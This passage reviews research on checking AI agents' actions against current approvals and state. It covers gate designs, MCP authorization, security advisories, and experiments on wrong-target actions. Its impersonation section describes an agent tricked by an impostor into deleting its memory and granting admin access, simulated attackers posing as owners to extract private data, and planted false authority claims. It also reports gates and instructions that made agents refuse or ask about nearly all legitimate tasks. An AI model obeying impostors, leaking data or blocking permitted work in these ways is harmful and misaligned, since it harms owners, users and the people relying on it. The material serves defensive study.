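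The first version checked whether the evidence was still current, whether all required earlier steps had finished, whether the evidence concerned the same target, and whether anyone had cancelled the work. The revised version separates approvals from the facts behind them, giving five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column gives examples from the shop.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Deleting `db-7041` |
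|---|---|---|
| Grant | A current approval or right covers the change | The engineer's approval is still in force |
| Premise | A fact on which the approval depends is still true | The database is still at the version the engineer saw |
| Dependency | The steps that had to come first have finished | The backup is complete |
| Binding | The evidence concerns the exact change that the system will make | The approval and the request both specify deleting `db-7041` |
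| Eligibility | The line of work that led to the change is still valid | Nobody has cancelled the agent's job |

The permission check covers grants and eligibility, and the state check covers premises and dependencies. Binding requires both checks to concern the same action. An agent that deletes a database after its backup request timed out would fail the state check because the deletion depends on the backup, even though the agent has valid approval and the right database.

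A policy specifies which kinds of evidence each change needs. Grants and binding are always required, and the developer decides which other kinds are. The evidence must come from the system responsible for the fact, so the approval service confirms that an approval is in force and the database service confirms the version. The agent can pass on references to this evidence, but its own statement that a database is a test database is not accepted as evidence.

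Santos-Grueiro calls a set of evidence for one change a candidate. Let σ be the current state of the systems, *c* the exact change, and *J* a candidate. With a word for each test, the validity condition is:

Valid(σ, *c*, *J*) = Complete(*J*) and Authentic(*J*) and Coherent(*J*) and Bound(*c*, *J*) and Current(σ, *J*)

In words, the candidate contains every kind of evidence that the policy requires, each piece comes from a source entitled to supply it, the pieces belong together, they concern this change, and they are true now. An agent may present several candidates, for example because two people have approved the same deletion. If *C* is the set of candidates, then:

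*c* is authorised if and only if Valid(σ, *c*, *J*) holds for at least one *J* in *C*.

Only the last of the five tests, "is it true now?", depends on σ, so its answer may change while the agent waits. The gate, a program called CommitGate, can settle the other four in advance. It runs all five before passing the change on, and the system that makes the change must then confirm that the evidence is still current in the same indivisible step as the change. CommitGate reports incomplete evidence as one kind of refusal and complete but no longer valid evidence as another. This helps in practice because missing evidence often means a developer has to fix the integration, whereas stale evidence means the agent should look again.

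### The ticket example

The following example motivates the coherence test. Suppose an agent needs approval to close a ticket, which is a record in a system for tracking requests. The ticket's version number rises whenever somebody changes it.

In the simplest case, somebody approves the closure while the ticket is at version 7 and then withdraws the approval. The withdrawal doesn't change the ticket, so a conditional write that requires version 7 still succeeds, and the agent closes the ticket without permission. The version check works correctly, but the ticket's version contains no information about the approval, so the system also has to check that the approval is still in force.

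Checking both the grant and the version is still not enough. Suppose approval 3 covers closing the ticket at version 7 and is still in force. A customer then adds a reply, creating version 8. Somebody issues approval 4 for closing version 8, then reads the reply and withdraws approval 4. Nobody withdraws approval 3, perhaps because it seems obsolete.

The ticket is now at version 8, and no approval in force covers closing it. The agent has evidence from both approvals, and can present it in three ways:

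| What the agent presents | Is the grant in force? | Does the premise match the ticket? | Do the two belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own premise, version 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval 4 with its own premise, version 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval 3 with the premise from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Two separate checks would refuse the first two combinations and accept the third. The permission check finds an approval in force, and the state check finds that the ticket is indeed at version 8. Both answers are correct, yet nobody has approved the closure of the ticket in its present state. The separate checks establish only that:

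some approval is in force, and some approval's premise is true.

The system needs to know that:

some approval is in force and *that approval's* premise is true.

*Coherence* closes this gap. Whoever issues a piece of evidence includes its candidate's identifier, and the gate refuses any candidate whose pieces of evidence carry different identifiers. In the third combination, the grant belongs to approval 3's candidate and the premise belongs to approval 4's, so the gate refuses the closure.

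An agent can mix evidence in this way without malice. For example, a harness that stores the latest valid approval in one place and the latest version of the ticket in another could combine them by accident. However, Santos-Grueiro reports mixed evidence only in constructed cases, which show that the error is possible but not how often it happens.

The coherence test can also refuse a change that somebody has approved. If approval 4 were still in force, it would permit closing the ticket, but the gate would refuse approval 3's grant combined with approval 4's premise. The agent could then present approval 4's grant and premise together, which the gate would accept, so the agent would need at most one extra attempt.

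A simpler remedy for this example is to write the version into the approval itself, as some prototypes in the same paper do. An approval for "closing the ticket at version 7" then can't be used as approval for version 8. Coherence is more general because it also keeps other evidence together, such as confirmation that a particular backup has finished.

Other designs from 2026 differ on which of these checks they require. CONTINUITY is a system of permits for exact actions. According to Santos-Grueiro, it checks for withdrawn permission at the last moment, but if a permit was issued when a ticket was at version 7, it still carries out the action after the ticket has moved to version 8. A Microsoft design called ADR 0030 leaves the application to check facts that the approval doesn't cover. With either design, a developer gets a late permission check but still has to supply some of the state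 check.

### Approvals held by another service

The shop may keep its approvals in a chat system and its databases with a cloud provider. The database service can then check a database's version and delete the database in one step, but it can't prevent the engineer from withdrawing the approval in the chat system during that step.

Santos-Grueiro handles this with a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use grant. The approval service checks the candidate and issues a reservation that specifies the exact change, the version of the target and an expiry time. The database service checks these details, uses up the reservation and makes the change in one indivisible step.

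The drawback is that an approval can remain effective for a short time after it is withdrawn. In one test, the approval service issues a reservation at tick 10 that expires at tick 12. If somebody withdraws the approval at tick 11, the change can still go through until tick 12, and the system refuses it at tick 13.

The maximum delay also depends on the clocks. If a reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. This is because the approval service's clock may be fast by ε when it sets the expiry time, and the other service's clock may be slow by ε when it checks that time. A shop that requires withdrawals to take effect immediately would need reservations it can cancel, or a way to coordinate both services when the change happens.

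### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro checked the model and its theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. In the model, anything can happen between an agent's actions, including people withdrawing approvals, changing the target or cancelling the work. The main theorem is that every change in the resulting log had a valid candidate when the system made it. If its assumptions hold, the proof applies whichever language model the developer uses, but it does not test working agents.

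It assumes the sources of evidence are honest and never use the same identifier for two candidates. If the approval service attaches a version 8 premise to approval 3, both carry the same identifier and the coherence test passes. An honest mistake, such as mislabeling a database, would also give the gate false evidence from a trusted source.

The policy must also be complete. An unchanged version doesn't show that nobody uses the database, so the shop's policy would have to require this as a separate premise. The proofs include an example in which an incomplete policy permits a forbidden change even though the gate works perfectly. But adding every conceivable condition would make the agent ask for approval unnecessarily. For example, an approval tied to the version of a whole record lapses when somebody edits a field irrelevant to the decision, and the agent then has to ask again.

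The theorem assumes that every change passes through the gate. An agent that also has the database password and a command line can delete the database directly, and the theorem doesn't apply to that deletion. The theorem also assumes that the check and the change form one atomic step, with no time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Santos-Grueiro also gives counterexamples for both assumptions.

The model also assumes that a version number never returns to an earlier value. A service could break this assumption by restoring an old backup along with its old numbering, for example, and stale evidence would then match again. The proofs apply to the model, not to the Python programs that implement it, and they don't cover crashes or policy changes.

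The proofs don't cover the agent's intent either. If the agent picks the wrong database and the engineer approves deleting it without noticing the mistake, the candidate can still pass all five tests.

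## What permission and approval checks in current products cover

Most permission controls in agent products compare the agent's request with something people set up earlier, such as a credential, rule or approval. Few check the object the request will change. Product documentation, source code and published security advisories show which ones do.

### Credentials, allowlists and sandboxes

An agent that connects to an outside service usually presents an access token, a string that the service accepts in place of a password. OAuth is the common standard for issuing tokens. The user logs in and agrees to certain *scopes*, such as reading or writing, and the service later checks whether those scopes cover the operation the agent requests.

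WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post by a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool named `delete_production_database`. The user granted the scope `admin:write` three hours earlier, the token is still valid, and the call goes ahead. WorkOS objects that nobody has confirmed the user is still there. A scope like `admin:write` also doesn't specify a database, so the service would accept a request to delete the wrong one.

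*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. Long tasks make this more likely. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, under recent guidance clients keep the scopes they already requested when they ask for more. The guidance also includes instructions for requesting refresh tokens, which let a client renew its access without a new login. This is convenient for a job that runs overnight, but by morning the agent may hold a broad set of rights that the user granted one at a time.

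With an allowlist, the harness compares the text of each new command with stored entries and runs any match without asking for approval. If the shop's entry covers the deletion tool with any arguments, the agent can delete either test database. An entry for one exact command is safer, but the harness still compares only text, and the name in the command may now refer to a different database.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. It uses some live information, because the operating system has to work out where a path leads before it can tell whether the file is inside the boundary, but it doesn't check whether the file is the right one. A sandbox is even less precise for the shop's databases, since an agent that must reach the database service to delete one database can also send it a request to delete another. Sandboxes are still useful because they limit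 the damage from every kind of mistake, including those nobody thought to write a rule about.

### Policy gates

A policy gate is a program that tests each tool call against written rules before the call runs. It can check facts about the target if somebody writes the rule and connects the gate to a source for those facts.

Muro's *After ‘Allow’* describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the order, the organisation has verified the supplier's account, and the amount is within the agent's authority, so the gate allows the payment. Three minutes later the organisation places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment reaches execution. Running the gate again at that point would help only if it checks fraud status.

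Muro advises recording which facts the decision depended on and which of them must still hold at execution. The supplier could change its headquarters, chief executive and brand without affecting the payment, but a change in one field from "no fraud hold" to "fraud hold" should stop it. The organisation should also decide beforehand what happens if the fraud service doesn't respond, instead of leaving the agent to improvise. For the shop's deletion, waiting is almost certainly right, because keeping an old database for another day costs very little.

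Existing policy languages can express such rules. Santos-Grueiro wrote the commit-time rule in Cedar, a language for authorization policies, and the Cedar version made the same decisions as CommitGate in 30 synthetic cases. But the surrounding code had to determine which facts were current and pass them to Cedar. An organization that installs a policy engine still has to build the code that reads the state of its databases.

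### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client* in the agent's harness calls them. The current version dates from 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) uses OAuth 2.1 for authorization, with the client making requests on a user's behalf. It requires clients to name the server they want a token for, and servers to reject tokens meant for any other server. A database service must therefore reject a token meant for a chat system. This ties the token to a server, but not to a particular database on it.

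A tool call consists mainly of a tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs. It doesn't list a check for whether the target has changed since the agent last saw it, but a server's developer can add one. In the specification's example of a failed call, the server rejects a departure date because it is in the past, which requires comparing the argument with today's date. The error goes back to the model so that it can correct the request. Similarly, a server could refuse to delete a database that is in use.

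The July version also removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to connect one call with the next, it now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. This makes target binding easier to inspect, because the target appears in the call, where the harness can check or display it. However, the model also has to copy the handle correctly. Under the protocol's guidance, holding a handle doesn't grant access, so servers should check the caller's authorization each time they receive one. That check won't catch an agent that confuses two handles belonging to the same user.

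MCP servers can also attach *annotations* to a tool, which are labels for whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without labels counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol stress that these labels are hints and enforce nothing, since a server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

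Even an accurate label describes the tool, not the particular call. `delete_database` has the same label whether the agent is about to delete `orders-test-old` or the database of customers' orders. A label that marks a tool as safe to repeat could also mislead. For example, a deletion request might time out after the service has carried it out, and a colleague might then create a new database under the old name. Deleting by name is normally safe to repeat, but if the agent retries here, it deletes the colleague's database.

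*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes making the labels more specific. A client would first send the arguments it intends to use and receive information about that particular call. The server could then warn that a deletion would affect a production database. The proposal is still a draft, and the Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations lists as an open question whether labels should be able to change between calls. The database could also change after the server responds but before the call is made.

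The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require state checks, but its Python toolkit supports them reasonably well. The documentation page *resolve* explains how a developer can have the server fill in a parameter from its own lookup instead of from the model's arguments. The lookup can also ask the user a question, and according to the documentation it runs again on every call. The shop could use it to find the last connection to a database before each deletion and to ask the engineer about any recent one.

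### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is planning a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for comments on the project's scope. Their questions cover how to authenticate an agent, how to limit its rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to tie its actions to a person who authorised them, and how to keep reliable logs.

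Booth and colleagues raise one question that comes close to a state check, which is whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context changes. Their example is an agent that gains access to new tools and combines data that the user may not be entitled to see together. This concerns the agent's situation, not the condition of the thing it is about to change. None of the questions covers how a system should establish that the agent has the right object, or that the facts behind an approval still hold.

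This is understandable in a project about identity. Next Generation Access Control is probably the most promising standard on the paper's list. It supports policy changes triggered by events, so the shop could use it to withdraw the right to delete a database as soon as somebody connects to that database.

The project may still address this. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

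### Approvals that covered too little

Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories, which vendors publish when they fix a flaw, for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and for OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on several of a user's machines. Each advisory had to name a version that fixed the flaw, an approval or similar rule, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or rule covered. Santos-Grueiro set these criteria before reading the advisories and excluded cases in which an agent had no approval or had forged one.

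In twelve of the seventeen, the approval never covered what the product carried out. In the other five, the approval was valid when the person gave it, but it stayed in force after the facts or the policy changed. The table groups them by what differed.

| What differed from the approval | Advisories | Did something change after the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The program that ran, or its arguments | 6 | No |
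| The machine or folder | 4 | No |
| The environment settings for a command | 1 | No |
| The version of a plugin | 1 | No |
| What an approved script, name, link or configuration entry contained or led to | 4 | Yes |
| The policy | 1 | Yes |

Rechecking the system just before execution would not have helped in the first twelve cases, because nothing had changed. The fault was in what the approval recorded, what the product showed the person, or how the product matched the two. In the four cases in the second row, a decision about one machine or folder took effect on another. These resemble wrong-target actions, but the model need not have been confused, because the error was in the product's own code.

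The five remaining cases are closer to the file races that Bishop and Dilger studied. Vendors filed four of these five under the standard category for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of the other twelve. The problem also occurs in software other than agents. Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, had a flaw in 2024 that let it rebuild a script after somebody had withdrawn approval for it.

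Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually at execution. Most compare the request with the approval or with current policy. Only three are state checks: that a script still has the content it had at approval, that a command name still leads to the same program, and that the working folder isn't a link to somewhere else. Seven fixes record more detail in the approval or show more to the person approving. The fix for the policy case leaves a short interval between check and execution, because the product checks the policy when it hands over a queued action, which then runs slightly later on another machine.

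The split of twelve to five is weak evidence of how common each kind of error is. Thirteen of the advisories come from OpenClaw, which fixed them in versions 2026.2.14 to 2026.8.1. The classification is Santos-Grueiro's own, although a language model independently coded twelve of the cases and agreed on eleven. Advisories also leave out an important kind of stale approval. If the engineer approves deleting `orders-test-old` and a colleague starts using it before the deletion runs, a product that still deletes it is working as designed, so its vendor has no flaw to announce.

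### What agent frameworks check when a tool runs

Many developers build agents with a framework that already includes an approval step. Santos-Grueiro also inspected three of these frameworks. The table lists the dates Santos-Grueiro consulted the software, not the dates the versions were released.

| Framework | Date | What ties the approval to the action | What it rereads when the tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|
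| LangChain 1.4.4 | 11 October 2026 | The position of the call among those awaiting approval | Neither the approval policy nor the outside system |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | None given; the paper's other inspections date from October 2026 | One confirmation releases all pending actions | Neither the approval policy nor the outside system |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | 11 October 2026 | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments | The recorded decision for that call |

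The fingerprint is a short code computed from the arguments, so a changed argument produces a different code. If an engineer approves deleting `db-7041` and the request later specifies `db-6120`, the OpenAI framework can detect the mismatch. If somebody starts using `db-7041` after the approval, the arguments stay the same, so the framework can't detect the change.

LangChain and OpenHands allow a longer unchecked interval between an agent's reading of a system and its action. An agent built with LangChain can read a database's status, ask to delete the database and wait for approval. If an engineer approves an hour later, the framework runs the waiting call directly, without giving the model a chance to check the status again. LangGraph 1.2.10, a related framework, also sets no expiry date on an approval and does not react if somebody withdraws it elsewhere.

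The coding agents differ too. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks a second time where a path leads when the agent opens a file, which is a state check, though a narrow one. Codex's documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to, so it's unclear what the software does.

A framework's developers can't know which facts matter to a shop's databases, so they can reasonably leave part of the check to the application. LangChain provides a documented hook that runs around each tool call, and Santos-Grueiro used it to add the missing checks in 187 lines of code. But a developer who sees a built-in approval step may easily assume that it already includes these checks. Santos-Grueiro also reported some authorization problems privately to maintainers, so later versions may behave differently.

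### What an approval prompt should show

MCP's specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the call's inputs beforehand. The model writes these inputs, so they show what the agent is about to request but not what the request will affect.

Some prompts show even less. Suppose the agent has confused the two test databases and asks the engineer, "Delete the old, unused test database?" This prompt only repeats the engineer's own request, so it would read the same if the agent had picked the right database. The engineer can't detect the mistake by reading it, and approves the deletion.

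A useful prompt contains facts that would look different if the agent were wrong, and the harness or the database service has to supply them. For the same mistaken deletion, the prompt might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | What the engineer sees | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved identifier | `db-6120`, named `orders-test` | The agent picked the other database |
| Environment | Account 4471, the shop's test account | The session is logged in to production |
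| Current version and use | Version 212, last connection at 02:00 today | The database is in use |
| Exact effect | Permanently deletes 14 tables; no backup found | The engineer thought that a backup existed |

The engineer probably won't recognise `db-6120`, and may not remember which name belongs to which database. They are much more likely to stop when they see the connection at 02:00, because they asked to delete something that nobody uses. The identifier and version are still necessary because the harness can use them in a conditional write. The account details have to come from outside the agent, or an agent in the wrong account will produce a prompt that wrongly reassures the engineer.

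The exact effect of a command is the hardest part to show. In two of the seventeen advisories, the product did not display all of a command's arguments, and the vendors fixed this by showing them in full. But even the full command may reveal little about what it does. If the agent asks to run `cleanup.sh`, the engineer needs to know which databases the script deletes, and if the script is complicated, it may be impossible to list them in advance. In that case, it is better for the agent to request each deletion separately, or to run the script with a credential that covers only the intended database.

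The prompt should also show when a lookup has failed, for example with "Last connection: unknown", so the engineer knows to check. If the line is left out, the prompt looks the same as one for a database with no recent connections.

All this makes prompts longer, and people already approve many of them with little scrutiny. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. The shop should therefore let the agent list and read databases without asking, and keep the detailed prompt for deletions and other changes it can't easily undo.

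## Experiments on agents that choose the right tool and the wrong target

Approval prompts exist partly to catch an agent that has picked the wrong target. Babu and Indukuri measured how often agents pick one. For each task they recorded the correct tool *T* and, where there is one, the correct target *E*. If an agent's action *a* uses the tool *t*(*a*) on the target *e*(*a*), it is a wrong-target action when

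*t*(*a*) = *T* and *e*(*a*) ≠ *E*.

A request can involve several targets, such as a recipient and an attachment, and a mistake in any one of them makes the action wrong. In some tasks, neither the request nor the records show which target the user meant. The agent should then ask, and acting on any target counts as wrong.

### Sixty tasks, five models and six methods

The tasks are short office jobs involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Five models (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted all 60 tasks with each of six methods, which gives 300 runs per method.

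| Method | Correct action | Wrong target | Held back or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: the model gets the request, the records and all the tools | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Only tools that the current step needs | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| A list of candidate targets | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate: act only if one candidate clearly fits best | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
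| Gate that also requires recorded evidence for the match | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No model chose the wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs. Only the two gates prevented wrong-target actions. Narrowing the choice of tools hardly helped, and giving the model a list of candidates made no difference.

### How the gate handles "email Alex about the launch"

The gate comes between choosing a tool and using it. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Alex, meaning Alex Chen on the launch team, but the company also employs Alex Kumar in customer success. The agent picks the email tool, which requires a recipient and can take a thread and attachments. It then searches the contacts, recent threads, calendar and staff directory for people called Alex, and keeps every plausible candidate.

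Next, the agent scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the request, and records its evidence, such as Chen's team and a recent thread about the launch. It sends the email only if the best score exceeds a threshold τ and beats the second-best score by more than a margin δ. Otherwise it asks the user which Alex they mean, and mentions the two teams so the question is easy to answer.

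The scores below are invented, with τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

| Situation | Chen | Kumar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records clearly connect Chen with the launch | 0.9 | 0.3 | Emails Chen |
| Both have written about the launch | 0.9 | 0.8 | Asks |
| Neither has much to do with it | 0.5 | 0.2 | Asks |
| The search misses Chen | none | 0.85 | Emails Kumar |
| Kumar has a long thread about a different product's launch | 0.6 | 0.95 | Emails Kumar |

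In the fourth row, the margin gives no protection because Kumar is the only candidate. The threshold could still stop the email if the agent scored Kumar at 0.3, as it did when it could see both people. But a model that finds only one Alex may well become more confident in him. In the last row, the search works but the agent is sure of the wrong person, so only a threshold above 0.95 would help.

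The gate can also allow an action that swaps two targets. Its formal rule for a required target checks only that the agent has identified something of the right type. If an engineer asks the shop's agent to copy `orders-test` over `orders-test-old`, the agent could confidently identify both databases, swap the source and destination, and still pass the gate.

In the experiment, the gate consisted of instructions rather than separate software. Babu and Indukuri told the models to compare the candidates and hold back when unsure, and the models did so. In a production system, the harness would need to enforce this.

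### What the gate costs

The direct method got 222 of its 300 runs right and 78 wrong. The confidence gate got 95 right and asked a question instead of acting in the other 205. Asking was the only correct response in 25 of those 205 runs, which came from five tasks with no identifiable target. The other 180 were on tasks that had one. The direct method got at most 53 of those 180 wrong, because its other 25 errors were on the five tasks with no identifiable target. The gate therefore asked in at least 127 runs where the direct method acted correctly.

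Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report no unnecessary questions, because they count a question as unnecessary only when a single candidate plausibly fits the request. If two people are called Alex and the records make clear which one the user means, asking which Alex doesn't count as unnecessary. Under a broader definition, about 65% of the confidence gate's runs on answerable tasks ended in an unnecessary question, as did about 72% of runs with the gate that requires evidence.

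Asking the user a question still does much less harm than sending an email to the wrong person. The experiment ends when the agent asks, so it records the task as incomplete, whereas a real user would usually answer and the agent could carry on. Asking is worthwhile before a deletion, but people would probably switch the gate off for email drafts that they will read anyway.

### Where the 26% comes from

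The errors of the direct method come from a few kinds of task.

| What makes the target hard to identify | Wrong target, direct method |
|---|---|
| Nothing: only one candidate fits | 0% |
| People or objects share a name | 20% |
| A document has several versions | 0% |
| The answer depends on time, such as which calendar event | 100% |
| A customer has several accounts or subsidiaries | 0% |
| Records are nearly identical | 0% |
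| The same name appears in several systems | 20% |
| Neither the request nor the records settle it | 100% |

The last row follows from the experiment's rules, because the direct method had to choose a target and any choice on these tasks counted as wrong. One of these tasks closely resembles the shop's request. The user wants an old launch plan deleted, several exist, and the models picked one and deleted it. Their compliance is informative, but the experiment didn't give them the option of asking which plan the user meant.

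The eight calendar tasks account for another 40 of the 78 errors. The models typically moved an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event itself. All five models disagreed with the answer key on all eight tasks, which is a reason to recheck the key. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that other annotators might disagree about when a request is clear enough to act on.

On the other 47 tasks, the model chose the wrong target in 13 of 235 runs with the direct method, or about 6%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents make this mistake in practice, because the researchers decided how many confusing tasks to include. The study shows that a model can choose the right tool every time and still choose wrong targets, but it doesn't establish that the gate works better than telling the model it may ask.

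### Agents that are free to ask

Zhao and colleagues gave agents that freedom. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent can search, open a record, permanently cancel a reservation or reply to the user. They varied how many reservations matched and what the search revealed about them. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

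| Matching reservations | What the search returns | Earlier models that cancel | Newest models that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One reservation, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

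Most of the earlier models stopped when they saw both reservations. This suggests that the list of candidates in Babu and Indukuri's experiment failed largely because the models had to act. A count was much less effective than a list, even though most models could report the count correctly when asked. When an earlier model opened the second record, 8% of runs ended in a cancellation, compared with 74% when it did not. The models chose whether to open the record, so some of that difference may be because more careful models opened it more often.

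Users can make matters worse by wrongly saying that only one record matches. Among 18 earlier models that reliably acted when there was only one match, adding "There is only one" to the request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search result showed a count of two. The newest models always opened the second record when they saw a count, but without any sign of a second reservation, they cancelled about as often as when only one existed.

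No gate can fix that last problem by itself, and Zhao and colleagues prove why. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. Suppose that everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same in both situations. Then α₁ = α₂, because the agent has nothing on which to base a different decision. Adding a check gives new probabilities β₁ and β₂, which must also be equal, so

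α₁ − β₁ = α₂ − β₂.

The check therefore blocks the same proportion of correct actions as of dangerous ones. The email gate has this problem when the search misses Alex Chen. A stricter threshold would make the agent ask more often, but it would ask just as often in a company that really has only one Alex. The agent needs a better search or an answer from the user.

### Two customers with the same name

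Zhao and colleagues also tested longer conversations using tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postcode and returns only the first match. None of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so for each of 87 tasks the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. Thirteen earlier models handled the requests, with another language model playing the customer.

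The table gives the results when the customer knows their street address. A leak means that the agent told the customer something from the namesake's records, such as an order number.

| What the customer lookup does | Changed the namesake's account | Leaked the namesake's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake exists | n/a | n/a | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the namesake | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
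| Returns the first match, which is the right customer | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Returns both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with part of the address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Requires a matching street before returning anyone | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Whether the agent changed the right account depended on the order in which the shop stored two customers with the same name. Using better models did little to prevent this mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when the lookup returned only the namesake, and in none when it returned both customers.

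Returning every customer with a matching name creates a privacy problem, because agents read both profiles to work out which one belonged to the customer. Hiding the house number reduced this problem, but agents then asked customers to choose between two street names, which revealed the namesake's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where that was possible. Requiring the street prevented both problems by design, so the informative result is that it did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

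An instruction did much worse. The researchers told the two newest models that a name and postcode do not identify a customer if the lookup warns that others may match. When the customer had a namesake, the models changed no accounts at all, so they never changed the wrong one. Even when the customer had no namesake, the warning and the instruction together cut completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

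The researchers created the collision that produced these rates, and such a badly designed lookup seems to be rare. They surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several possible matches. Many others cut off long lists without any notice, but most of them allow at least ten results, which is enough to show two customers. The researchers chose the software by hand and used language models to classify it, so the survey is only a rough guide.

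### People who pretend to be somebody else

The street check works only if the customer is honest, because anyone who knows the street could get into the account. An agent has to identify both the person giving instructions and the object it acts on, and a name is weak evidence for either.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to trick agents running on OpenClaw. One agent belonged to a researcher called Chris and took instructions through the chat service Discord. Another person changed their display name to "Chris" and asked for privileged actions. The agent refused because it noticed that the account's user ID had not changed with the name. The impostor then opened a private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted the files containing its memory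 and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would have made the evidence available in the new channel. This single case gives no failure rate, but it shows that an agent can perform a check in one conversation and omit it in the next. Ordinary code can contain the same mistake. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes an OpenClaw allowlist that accepted either a user's fixed ID or their display name, so anyone could pass the check by changing their display name to one on the list. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar fault in which a duplicate name sends work to the wrong agent.

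Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the request goes to an impostor. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites another case from the Discord study, in which two agents rightly distrusted an email but then tried to check with the owner by messaging the account that might have been compromised.

Zhang and Yang (2025) measured impersonation more systematically in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. In their simulations, one agent (the defender) held a person's private information and another (the attacker) tried to extract it. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions to get more information, then the defender's to prevent this. The table shows five scenarios in which every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

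| Attacker | Defender | Leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Has general privacy instructions | 3.4% |
| Claims that the person has consented, and that it's urgent | Has general privacy instructions | 76.0% |
| Makes the same claims | Requires the person to confirm | 2.5% |
| Poses as the person and confirms | Requires the person to confirm | 42.2% |
| Poses as the person and confirms | Verifies the sender at every step | 7.1% |

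The score depends on how soon the defender leaks information as well as whether it does, so it is not the share of conversations with a leak. Information revealed in the defender's first action counts fully, while information revealed in its second counts for only about 37%. In the fourth row, a false belief defeated a permission check. The defender required consent and received a message granting it, but the attacker had sent that message from its own account. Verifying the sender is a state check because it establishes who gave the consent.

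The figures depend heavily on the model. When the larger GPT-4.1 was defending, the same impersonation scored 6.8% against the consent rule and zero against verification. Zhang and Yang also tried the attack on GPT-5.1, which was using a real Outlook account in a browser, and the attack succeeded in three of five attempts.

Other tests show why such experiments need a baseline without deception. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put a false claim of authority into the memory of models from six vendors. Anthropic's models never acted on explicit claims in more than 2,400 trials, although the paper also describes a way to get past this resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its rules in 62% of trials even without a false claim. In *MemArena* (2026), two small models disclosed so much to everyone that pretending to be the owner could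 hardly get them to disclose more.

An agent can also use somebody else's identity without anyone trying to deceive it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tests agents whose memory contains another user's login from an earlier task. When the memory omitted the login's owner, a DeepSeek model's first login was as the other user in 16 of 35 runs. When the memory included the owner, this never happened, and in 34 of the 35 runs the model looked up the right password and logged in as the person it was working for.

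## Experiments on facts and approvals that change before the agent acts

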